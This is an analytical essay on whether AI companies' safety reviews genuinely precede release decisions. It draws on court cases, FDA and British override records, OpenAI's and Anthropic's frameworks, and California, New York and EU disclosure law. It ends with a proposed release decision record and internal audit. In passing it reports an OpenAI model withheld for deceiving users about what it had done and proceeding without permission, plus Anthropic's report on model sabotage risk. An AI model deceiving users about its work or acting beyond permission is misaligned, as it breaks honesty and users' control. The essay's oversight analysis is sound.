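Judges reviewing an environmental study today typically ask whether the agency's action was reasonable and reasonably explained, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). A decision about the 2020 census shows that an official can meet that standard and still mislead people about why he acted.

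In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the secretary of commerce, decided to ask every US household about citizenship. He wrote that the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The department had sent a letter asking for the question in December 2017. Anyone who compared that letter with Ross's explanation would have seen a request, then a period of study, then a decision.

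Internal files showed that Ross's department had gone to great lengths to get that letter from the Justice Department "(or any other willing agency)" (quoted in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'*, 2019). In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that the stated reason seemed contrived. He wrote that judges' review would be an "empty ritual" if they had to accept such explanations (quoted in The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold*, 2019). The law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) noted the odd result that the reason failed even though it was reasonable and reasonably explained. The Court voted five to four to send the matter back to the department, and the government gave up on the citizenship question within weeks.

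The ruling is narrow. Roberts accepted that officials often have unstated reasons, and that a new secretary may arrive with a policy in mind and look for support. The Census Bureau's experts had advised against the question, and the Court let Ross weigh the evidence differently. It objected because he gave only one reason, and the files suggested that reason had played no real part in his decision.

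By the same standard, a chief executive who overrules the safety reviewers and explains why has done nothing improper. It would be improper for him to ask the head of safety for a memo requesting a wider release, "so that we can learn from real use", and then approve the release as the safety team's idea. The memo would be dated earlier than the approval, as the Justice Department's letter was. To recognize the deception, an outsider would have to know who first suggested the wider release.

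### Memos for readers with nothing left to decide

A third case depended on what a document was for. In 1971 the retailer Sears asked for memoranda from the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board. The agency handles complaints of unfair treatment by employers and unions, and the general counsel decides which ones go forward. American law lets the public see most government documents but protects internal advice, because officials might be less frank if they expected their advice to become public.

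In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished advice given before a decision from explanations given after it. When the general counsel's office at the National Labor Relations Board decided to drop a case, it sent a memorandum to a regional director, who then had to dismiss the charge. The Court ordered the agency to release those memoranda because the director had no decision to make that secrecy could have improved. It allowed the agency to withhold memoranda that told a director to pursue a case, because they contained the lawyers' strategy for a dispute that was still going on. Under this ruling, the agency still posts its dismissal memoranda online, on its *Advice Memos* page.

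The Court's reasoning suggests asking whether a safety assessment reached its most important reader while that reader still had something to decide. A system card normally doesn't, which is fine because the company publishes it to explain a release. But an internal report should reach the chief executive before the decision is made. Problems start when a company offers a system card as proof that it had such a report.

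The justices admitted that the line isn't always clear, because an opinion that explains one decision can also guide the next. A system card can do the same if reviewers of the next model reuse its tests and its interpretation of ambiguous results. The Court also held that earlier advice loses the protection given to advice if officials expressly adopt it as their reasoning. Similarly, a company that cites an internal report as the reason for a release makes the report part of its explanation, which gives outsiders a stronger claim to know what was in it.

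### Consultation while minds can still change

English law has a looser test of timing. In *Gunning* (1985), parents challenged plans by the London borough of Brent to close and merge schools, and the judge quashed the council's decision. He adopted four requirements proposed by the parents' barrister, Stephen Sedley. A public body that consults people must do so while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for an intelligent reply, allow enough time, and conscientiously take the replies into account.

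Under *Gunning*, a council may consult on a plan it already prefers, as long as a good reply could still change its mind. A council can close its mind without signing anything, so *Gunning* covers cases that the whaling test would miss, such as a chief executive who has made no promise to a customer but has told colleagues that the launch will happen whatever the reviewers find. But *Gunning* is harder to apply, because it is easier to establish when a contract was signed than when someone made up their mind.

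The UK Supreme Court endorsed the four requirements in *Moseley* (2014). The London borough of Haringey had asked residents about a plan to make poorer households pay more council tax after the government cut its funding. Its letter implied that the cut left no other choice, although the council could have raised the tax for everyone, reduced services or spent its reserves. The justices ruled the consultation unlawful because people couldn't respond sensibly without knowing about the options the council had rejected. They didn't order a new one, partly because it would have come so late. By the time people win a case about timing, the decision has often already taken effect.

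### What a favourable review is worth

Judges can demand the files behind a safety assessment, but most readers see only its conclusion. These readers can still estimate how much to trust it if they have a rough idea of how often reviews merely follow leadership's decision. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose again that 80 out of 100 models are safe to release. An independent review is favourable for 90% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones, so 72 safe models and 4 unsafe ones get favourable reviews. A favourable review therefore raises the probability that a model is safe from 80% to 72/76, or about 94.7%.

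Now suppose that a share *s* of reviews simply follow a decision to release. These reviews are always favourable. That makes no difference to the 76 models that an independent review would have approved anyway. It only matters for the other 24, because a share *s* of those refusals now turn into approvals. Two thirds of the 24 are unsafe, so every safe model that gets through this way brings two unsafe ones with it. The probability that a model with a favourable review is safe becomes

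(0.72 + 0.08*s*) / (0.76 + 0.24*s*)

If half of all reviews follow the decision, this is 0.76/0.88, or about 0.864. If nine out of ten do, it is 0.792/0.976, or about 0.811, which is barely higher than it would be with no review.

| Share of reviews that follow the decision | Model is safe, after a favourable review | Model is safe, after an unfavourable review | Ten favourable reviews in a row |
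|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.947 | 0.333 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.864 | 0.333 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.333 | 0.78 |

Without any review, the chance that the model is unsafe is 20%. After a favourable review, it falls to about 5% if all reviews are independent, 14% if half of them are, and 19% if only a tenth are.

An unfavourable review is equally strong evidence that a model is unsafe in every row. A review that follows a decision to release is never unfavourable, so every unfavourable review must come from an independent reviewer. If half the reviews are independent, the independent reviewers reject 4 safe models and 8 unsafe ones. If a tenth are independent, the expected numbers are 0.8 and 1.6. Unfavourable reviews become rarer as *s* rises, but one in three of the rejected models is still safe.

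An unfavourable review suggests that the analysis came before the decision only if leaders wanted to release. If they already preferred to wait, the review may have followed their decision. The evidence is strongest when a refusal disrupted a plan that leadership clearly cared about.

### What a run of approvals reveals

The same assumptions can be used to judge a track record. The probability that a single review is favourable is 0.76 if all reviews are independent, 0.88 if half are, and 0.976 if a tenth are. Raising each figure to the tenth power gives the probability of ten favourable reviews in a row, which is 0.06, 0.28 and 0.78 respectively.

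Someone who initially thought the three values of *s* equally likely should, after ten approvals, assign about 6% to full independence, 25% to the middle case and 70% to the worst. These figures come from dividing each probability by the sum of the three. If one of the ten reviews had been unfavourable, they would be about 26%, 49% and 25%, which removes most of the case for the worst value. For the same reason, the two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally requested are more informative than a longer list of approvals would be, even though outsiders don't know how many reviews there were in all.

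A run of approvals is weaker evidence against a company than this suggests, mainly because teams withdraw weak proposals before the formal review. A product team that hears from a reviewer over lunch that its safeguards won't pass has good reason to fix them before submitting. Suppose all reviews are independent, but teams find out early and withdraw nine out of ten proposals that would have been refused. Of 100 proposals, 76 are then approved and 2.4 refused on average, so about 97% of formal reviews are favourable. The probability of ten favourable reviews in a row is 0.73, nearly the same as at a company where nine reviews in ten follow leadership's decision.

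The two companies would have almost identical records, yet a favourable review would mean 0.947 at the first and 0.811 at the second. The first company is arguably working better than one that lets poor proposals reach the review and then refuses them. An outsider would need to know about proposals that teams withdrew or changed before the review to tell the two apart, and companies rarely count those.

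Publication causes a similar problem. Companies publish system cards when they release models, so the public sees few assessments that ended in a decision not to release. If outsiders see only favourable assessments, they should expect to see ten in a row at any company, and they can't learn anything about *s* from that record.

The calculation also treats the ten models as unrelated. Successive models from one company share training methods, safeguards and often reviewers, so ten approvals may provide no more evidence than approvals of two or three unrelated models. Independent reviewers under no pressure may also refuse few models because they are too easily satisfied or have poor tests.

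Finally, *s* probably isn't the same for every model. Leaders have little reason to interfere with the review of a minor update, but a lot of reason to interfere when investors are waiting for a flagship model. A company could have an excellent average and still produce a worthless review of its flagship model, where the review matters most.

### Signs to look for

Because a track record is such weak evidence by itself, it helps to look at how a particular review came about. The court cases and the calculation suggest six warning signs to check for, though each can have an innocent explanation.

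| What to check | What suggests that the decision came first | What could produce it innocently |
|---|---|---|
| Order of dates | Leadership set a firm launch date before the first draft of the assessment | Reviewers had the main results early and wrote them up late |
| Commitments that are costly to undo | The company signed customer contracts with no condition about safety | Suppliers of computing capacity need months of notice for any launch |
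| Real alternatives | The paper compares the plan only with options nobody would accept | Staff had already ruled out the serious rivals, for good reasons |
| Changes between drafts | A warning became milder although no new evidence arrived | The first draft overstated the result and a colleague corrected it |
| Recorded dissent | Nobody objected in a close case | Reviewers resolved their differences in conversation, or a new test settled the matter |
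| Past decisions that changed | No review ever delayed or altered a release | Teams fixed or withdrew weak proposals before the review |

A commitment deserves more attention the harder it would be to break. Launch dates often slip, and a company that has moved several can move another. A contract that promises a customer the model by a certain day is closer to what NOAA signed. The easiest way to tell whether a commitment is worrying is to look for the condition that NOAA left out. If the contract lets the company postpone delivery when its safety review isn't complete, signing early does little harm. Reserving computers that could run any model is less worrying still.

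It is more useful to check whether anyone worked out what the rival options would cost and how they would be carried out than to count the options. Staff seldom do that work for an option they know will be rejected. *NEPA Cases 2005*, a digest of court decisions on environmental studies, includes a ruling that accepted a Forest Service study with just two options, the proposed plan and doing nothing. Two can be enough if leadership would seriously consider both, but adding more doesn't help if they are included only for show.

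Drafts show whether a conclusion changed as evidence came in. A reader can compare each change in wording with the test results that arrived the same week. If the warnings became stronger after bad results and milder after good ones, the test results were shaping the assessment. Drafts that never change are harder to judge, because the results may all have supported the same conclusion, or the writers may have known from the start what they had to conclude.

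Recorded dissent is a good sign mainly when someone answered it. A reasoned reply or a further experiment shows that the reviewers were still thinking, whereas a company can keep a few mild objections on file for appearance. A complete lack of dissent means more in a close case than in an easy one, and the test scores help show which kind of case it was.

A past decision that changed is probably the hardest sign to fake, because delaying a launch costs money. But a company whose product was late for technical reasons could still attribute the delay to safety and gain some credit for it. The claim is more believable if the reviewers objected before the delay, and if the model or its safeguards had changed by the time it was released.

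Each of these signs is worth knowing about, but none proves much alone. Suppose an observer thinks a favourable review is as likely as not to have followed the decision, then learns that the company signed an unconditional customer contract before the review. If such contracts turn up in 60% of the cases where the review followed the decision and 20% of the cases where it didn't, the odds are now three to one that this review followed the decision. On the earlier assumptions, the probability that the model is safe is a quarter of 0.947 plus three quarters of 0.8, or about 0.84, which leaves a 16% chance that it is unsafe. If she had learned that there was no such contract, that chance would be about 10%.

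A second sign adds as much evidence as the first only if it has a separate cause, and often it doesn't. A rushed launch can lead to an early date, a single draft and no written dissent, and an observer who treats these as three independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

The signs will also lose some of their value once companies know people look for them, as Kleinfeld predicted for government. Staff can stop writing things down, hold back early drafts or pick reviewers who already agree. Commitments to outsiders are harder to hide, because a customer keeps its own dated copy of the contract.

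## What a release decision record should contain and who should see it

A release decision record shows who decided what about a model, when, on what evidence and despite what objections. Most signs that a decision was made too early would appear in it, so a company that fears embarrassment has a reason to record little. How much the record contains then depends on what the company has promised to write down and what the law requires.

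A company has most reason to leave out of the record any override, meaning a leadership decision that goes against the reviewers' recommendation. A good test of any promise or law about records is therefore whether it requires companies to record overrides. An override may be the right decision, and a chief executive who could never make one would not really have the final say.

### OpenAI's two rulebooks

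In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to document the relevant reports to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for each major deployment.

Each of these promises covers only one side of a disagreement. The internal file must contain the SAG's reasoning, but OpenAI doesn't promise to record why leadership rejected it. The public gets leadership's reasons, but not necessarily the SAG's recommendation. An employee who asked for the summary could compare it with the release and notice a mismatch. She would then have to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company, with whatever protection the law gives whistleblowers.

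The word "major" also leaves room for argument. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the blog post that introduced the framework, that it would keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release. A day earlier it had launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, and a spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. That may have been a fair description, but OpenAI itself decides which of its models need a report.

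In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, informed by recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group and outside experts "as available and appropriate". It also commits to publishing details of its assessments when a model launches, but it doesn't promise summaries for staff or a public explanation of the decision.

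The newer rulebook is stricter in one respect. The written justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it would stop being valid, which makes the record harder to forget once it is filed. OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. This is mostly fair on disclosure, but the campaigners slightly overstate the difference on outside testing, because OpenAI's older commitment to work with third parties also applies only when the company thinks a deployment warrants it.

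The difference matters because only the newer document is enforceable under California's Senate Bill 53. OpenAI (2026) said when it published that document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires. A failure to document the SAG's reasoning would therefore probably not bring a fine on its own.

### What the companies publish now

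OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers the models' dangerous abilities, their safeguards and their use inside the company. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting this.

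However, "we" could mean the SAG, the chief executive or both. OpenAI also writes that it applied its strongest safeguards yet, which could be true even if the SAG thought them too weak. OpenAI could have written all of those sentences even if leadership had overruled the group.

Under Anthropic's rules, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the internal criticism of a Risk Report, but the public normally reads a report that the two deciding executives have approved. In October 2025, however, the company published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, together with a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. The team broadly accepted the conclusion but criticised parts of the argument. Publishing criticism is easier when the reviewers agree with the result, but the pilot shows that a company can publish its reviewers' own words alongside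 its official view.

Google publishes a model card with its main releases and has added separate reports on the tests under its Frontier Safety Framework. These reports help readers learn whether a model reached an alert threshold, but they are less useful for finding out which of Google's councils approved the response or whether anyone on them objected. Google has also published late. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before the model card.

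OpenAI gave unusually specific reasons for not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* relays a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Outsiders therefore know what the researchers found and that the company acted on it, but not whether the SAG recommended the cancellation or whether leadership needed persuading.

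### California's law and the good-faith exception

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework describing, among other things, how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. By the time it releases a model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising the risk assessments and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card can serve as the report.

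None of this requires a company to disclose what its reviewers recommended. If the framework lets the chief executive overrule them, the company can release a model against their advice and still comply with the framework. It can also summarise the test results accurately without mentioning the dispute.

For models it uses only internally, a developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal-use assessments public. Late amendments dropped that provision and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

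The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is more promising. If a company announced that its review process had found the safeguards sufficient when the review group had found the opposite, that could well be misleading, even if the chief executive sincerely disagreed with the group. But the same late amendments exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, and a company that doesn't mention its reviewers has made no statement about them.

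Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. In the hypothetical option paper on the borderline model, a four-week wait cost $50 million. A company weighing only those two figures would not wait, so the law has to work mainly through embarrassment and the threat of larger lawsuits.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, within days of the release of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The group said that the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI used the model widely internally, and that the company had not put them in place.

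OpenAI replied in a statement to Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the SAG, had indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

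The framework offers some support for both readings. Its list of safeguards for High cyber ability includes protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. The phrase about a conjunction with long-range autonomy appears in the neighbouring column, where OpenAI describes the harm it wants to prevent. The Midas Project's reading follows the list of requirements more closely, while OpenAI's explains the requirement's purpose.

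A dated record could show when OpenAI adopted the narrower reading, which the text can't. If OpenAI had adopted it months earlier, it was applying a badly drafted rule as intended. If it did so after learning that GPT-5.3-Codex would otherwise need more safeguards, it had fitted the rule to the release. OpenAI's reply also shows that the company is willing to cite the SAG publicly when the group's view supports it. Readers could trust such citations more if OpenAI also had to report when the group disagreed.

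No public ruling has decided the complaint. Since May, similar complaints have been harder to bring because the newer framework OpenAI uses for SB 53 does not include the disputed safeguard. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, but under older and broader laws. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices.

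### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep their safety protocols for five years and show unredacted copies to state officials, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

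The final version still differs from California's law. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists public frameworks, disclosures at each deployment and quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use among the main duties. A company could perform all of these without revealing that its leaders had overridden an internal safety assessment.

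New York could close the gap without passing another law. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, the amendments give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The department might use that power to require deployment disclosures to include the reviewers' recommendation, though a developer could challenge such a rule in court as going beyond the act.

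The European Union comes closest to asking companies for a record of the release decision itself. Companies can voluntarily sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done so. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a model report containing a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and a description of how the company decided to proceed. The public receives at most a summary of this report.

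The Code includes a specific question about whether outside experts influenced the decision, but none about dissent by staff. If the chief executive overruled the reviewers, it would be hard to describe the decision honestly without mentioning that, but a company could describe its usual procedure and leave out what happened in the particular case.

The Code also has companies divide responsibility for risk among those who oversee it, own it, monitor it and provide assurance about it. This gives another OpenAI board a claim to be informed, because the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee these risks for EU purposes. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on such models, demand documents, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a far more serious threat to a large developer than California's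 penalty.

### A drug approved over its reviewers' objections

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long had disclosure rules that reveal when officials overrule its reviewers. When it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish its review file within 30 days. The file includes a summary of the reviewers' conclusions, their disagreements and how the agency resolved them. An official who disagrees with the summary must write a separate review. Managers may not alter a scientific review once it is final.

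In June 2024 the FDA widened its approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. It had previously approved the treatment only for four- and five-year-olds who could walk, but now approved it for most patients aged four or older, including those who could no longer walk. In a trial of 125 boys, Elevidys had not significantly improved the main outcome, a score of motor ability. The agency's reviewers concluded that the evidence didn't support the wider use.

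Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled the reviewers and two of his senior officials. He wrote in a memo that he was persuaded by the results on other measures, such as how quickly boys could get up from the floor. The agency published the memo and the reviewers' objections, so anyone could see that the staff had relied on the outcome declared in advance, while Marks had relied on secondary outcomes.

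In 2025 two patients who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, and the FDA later restricted the drug to patients who can walk. Doctors and families who had read the file already knew that the agency's own experts doubted the drug's benefit, which matters when a treatment carries a serious risk. The deaths don't prove that those experts were right about whether the drug works.

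Publication didn't stop Marks, but it did make him give a reason specific enough for other scientists to challenge. The formal reviews can't show every conversation he had before he decided. AI companies could easily copy two features of this system by letting reviewers own their finished reviews and requiring the person who overrules them to write and sign a separate explanation.

The FDA's system shares a weakness with system cards, which is that outsiders have seen much less of the reasoning behind refusals than behind approvals. The agency kept most of its refusal letters secret until 2025, when it began to publish them.

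### A minister's written order

British government departments disclose overrides in a much shorter document. The most senior civil servant in each department, known as its accounting officer, answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the official can't defend as lawful, proper, feasible and good value, the official asks for a written order, called a ministerial direction. If the minister gives the order, the official must carry it out, but the minister becomes responsible for the decision. The written request and the order go to the head of the National Audit Office, who informs a parliamentary committee, and the government normally publishes them.

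In June 2015 Richard Heaton, the senior official at the Cabinet Office, asked ministers for a direction before paying £3 million to Kids Company, a charity with poor finances and influential supporters. Ministers gave the direction, and the charity closed in August, days after receiving the money. In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the senior official at the Home Office, asked for a direction before starting a scheme to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. He wrote that the evidence that it would deter people from crossing the Channel was too weak to show that it was good value. The home secretary, Priti Patel, replied that a lack of reliable modelling shouldn't delay a policy she expected to work. A new government abandoned the scheme in 2024.

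Ministers went ahead both times, so officials can't block a decision by asking for a direction. They may also ask for one without thinking the minister is wrong. Officials requested unusually many in 2020, when the government was spending huge sums on the pandemic before anyone could show that the spending was good value. Under this procedure, officials don't have to resign or defy a minister to say that they can't vouch for a decision.

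A safety reviewer could use something similar. If leadership rejected the SAG's recommendation, the chair could ask the chief executive for a signed instruction, copied to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) before the release. This would take perhaps an hour and leave the final decision with leadership. Its main effect might come earlier, since a chief executive who would have to sign the instruction may decide to wait the extra two weeks instead.

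The procedure depends on the official's willingness to ask for a written direction. Accounting officers have a personal duty to Parliament, a published set of tests and colleagues who have asked before. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair of its Safety Advisory Group, so the company would need to make the request automatic whenever leadership's decision differs from the group's recommendation.

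| Rule or practice | Who receives the information | Would an override show? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Staff can request the SAG's recommendation; the public gets the company's reasons | To an employee who compares the two |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Mainly OpenAI itself and regulators | Perhaps, in the written justification |
| California's SB 53 | The public; a state office for internal use | Only if the company chooses to mention it |
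| New York's RAISE Act | The public and a state department | Only if the company mentions it, unless the department adds a rule |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office; the public gets at most a summary | Probably, if the company describes the particular decision honestly |
| FDA review files | The public | Yes, with both sides' reasons |
| British ministerial directions | Auditors, Parliament and usually the public | Yes, with both letters |

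### A specimen record

Suppose the chief executive in the earlier example decides to launch the borderline model on 15 October, although most reviewers wanted to wait for the laboratory study. The fictional specimen below shows what the file could contain and who could see each entry. The board's safety committee would see every entry in full on the day of the decision, and the regulator would see every entry by the day of the release.

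| Field | Specimen entry | What the public sees at release |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Version 7; the biology tests used version 6, which had slightly less training | All of it |
| Request | Head of product, 1 September: "Should we release this model and, if so, when and to whom?" | Nothing |
| Earlier commitments | Customer contract for 15 October, signed 20 August; the company may postpone delivery until the safety review is complete | That a conditional contract existed |
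| Test plan | Fixed on 25 August, with the number of days, tools and attempts for each test | The plan, without dangerous details |
| Results | 18 September: three tests below the threshold, two above. 23 September: a repeat of one high test fell just below | Both sets of scores |
| Missing evidence | Four-week laboratory study, not yet started | All of it |
| Options rejected | Vetted customers only; wait for the study; do not release this version. One paragraph on the cost and risk of each | The list and a sentence on each |
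| Reviewers' first views | 19 September, before leadership stated a preference: all five for waiting | The count |
| Changes of view | 24 September: one reviewer moved to "release" because of the repeated test | The count and the reason |
| Recommendation | 25 September: wait for the study, by four to one | All of it |
| Decision | Chief executive, 2 October: release to everyone on 15 October with the new filters | All of it |
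| Override | Yes | "Yes" |
| Reason for override | If the model is over the threshold, reviewers expect $1 billion of harm from a release now; the chief executive expects $100 million because he trusts the filters more | The reason, with or without the figures |
| Reply from reviewers | The filters have not faced attackers with laboratory experience | A summary that the reviewers approve |
| Conditions | The study starts at once; withdraw the model from general use if it finds the model over the threshold | All of it |
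| Outcome | Due 6 November, a week after the study ends | The result, when it arrives |

The entry on the reason for the override shows exactly where the reviewers and the chief executive disagree. The reviewers' estimate is well above the earlier break-even figure of about $310 million and the chief executive's is well below it, so a director who reads the file knows to ask about the filters. If the chief executive had written only that he had "carefully considered all views", she wouldn't know what to ask about.

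At present, a company can leave an override out of its system card without saying anything untrue. If it had to state whether an override occurred, a false "no" would be a false statement about how it manages risk, which is much closer to what SB 53 forbids.

The entry on first views stops leadership from persuading the group to change its mind before the formal recommendation and then truthfully reporting that it overrode no one. The entry on the outcome would let a board look back at the overrides after a few years and check how often the chief executive's judgement had been better than the reviewers'. If that judgement turned out to be good, the board would have grounds to trust it.

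The record should take little extra work if staff fill it in as they go. Reconstructing it after launch would take much longer, and people would remember their doubts less clearly. For a minor update that no reviewer questions, half the fields could be blank.

### Candour, secrets and lawsuits

Reviewers may be less frank if they expect strangers to read their words. A junior tester might soften "I think this could kill people" if it could appear in a newspaper, or say it only in conversation. The FDA's experience suggests that this problem is manageable, because its reviewers of Elevidys objected in writing even though they knew the agency publishes its files. But they were civil servants with secure jobs, and we can't tell from one case how many others kept quiet. Publishing how many reviewers held each view, and giving their names only to the board and the regulator, would keep most of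 the benefit and expose individuals much less.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding the record. A competitor could learn something from the details of a training method or a security system, but very little from knowing that four out of five reviewers wanted to delay a release. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets from their published documents if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

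Dangerous details need more care, because a report that explained exactly how testers got past a biological filter would help people who want to cause harm, and even the name of a failed test might give them a hint. Redaction can address this risk if someone other than the company's publicity staff sets the limits. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the sensible terms negotiated by Apollo Research, a firm that began assessing OpenAI's models from inside the company in November. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. A release record could follow the same rule and also bar anyone from redacting the fact that an override occurred.

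Company lawyers will object most strongly to the liability that a decision record could create. If a model later causes harm, a signed page showing that the chief executive rejected the reviewers' advice would be key evidence against the company. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's suit over the attack calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and seeks the profits from the practices it challenges. Cautious lawyers may well respond to the suit by advising clients to discuss overrides by telephone so that there is no written record.

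Part of this fear is useful, because a leader who expects to defend an override in court will think about it longer. But it does harm if leaders override just as often and write less down. Lawmakers could make a missing record worse for a company than an awkward one, for instance by letting a court assume that an undocumented release went against the reviewers' advice. They could also protect part of the file. Congress has barred lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, so that investigators can concentrate on causes. Similar protection for reviewers' written opinions would encourage frankness, but it would be hard to justify for the chief executive's reasons for ignoring those opinions.

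Disclosure to a regulator alone would avoid most of these problems, but it would hide overrides from customers and independent researchers. It also works only if the regulator gets the file and has staff who can understand it. California's recent experience is discouraging. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, and no court has tested the allegation. A legal duty to hand over a standard record by the release date would leave less room for dispute than a subpoena after an accident.

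Delaying publication also protects secrets, but companies replace AI models quickly. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra. If the public learned of an override a year later, customers might already have used several newer models approved by the same people in the same way. Companies therefore need to disclose an override and the main reason for it on the day of the release. They could publish the longer reviews six months later, after they have had time to fix the weaknesses the reviews describe.

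## Auditors, dissent channels and outside reviewers

A complete release record can still mislead. It may give the date the chief executive approved a model but omit the phone call a week earlier that settled the matter. Someone has to compare the record with contracts, drafts and people's memories to find such omissions, and then report any discrepancies. An auditor on the company's payroll, an employee who disagreed with the decision or an outside reviewer could do this. All of them need the company's cooperation, which gives leadership some leverage over them.

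### An auditor who answers to the board

Part-time directors learn about a company's risks mostly from its executives, who may tell the directors what they want to hear. Schuett proposes internal audit partly as a remedy for this. In his arrangement, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report. If the auditor reported to the chief executive instead of the board, the chief executive, who has the most to lose from a bad finding, could delay it or cut the auditor's budget.

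Schuett suggests that internal auditors at a frontier developer examine how the company decides which tests to run. They could also sit in on discussions of the results, because the people who build a model often test it during training and may unintentionally play down a worrying score. Auditors could interview staff to find out whether a team follows the safety framework in substance or only as a formality. He also suggests that they take reports from whistleblowers, which internal auditors don't usually do. An engineer whose research lead had threatened to fire her could then go to someone outside his control without taking secrets out of the company.

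Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors annoy busy people and slow them down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he finds it plausible that internal auditors would have found flaws in that work and delayed the release by weeks or months. Managers can also informally weaken an auditor's independence, so he wants outside reviewers as well. Much also depends on who is hired, since most internal auditors know finance and few candidates know both auditing and frontier AI.

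When Schuett revised his paper in 2024, no frontier developer appeared from public information to have an internal audit function. A year later, in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that anyone was checking these companies' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Outside evaluators tested particular models, and certification firms checked information security.

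Large listed companies such as Alphabet, Google's parent, have internal auditors, but it isn't publicly known whether they examine how Google DeepMind decides to release a model. Anthropic has filed for a stock market listing and may soon need internal auditors too, because the New York Stock Exchange requires the companies it lists to have an internal audit function. But auditors hired to check revenue figures won't necessarily review how the company interpreted a test of its model's bioweapons capabilities.

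Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage the most serious risks adequately, and the results must reach the board or an equivalent body. The Code lets each company decide who does the assessment, so internal audit is one way to comply.

### What the auditors would look at

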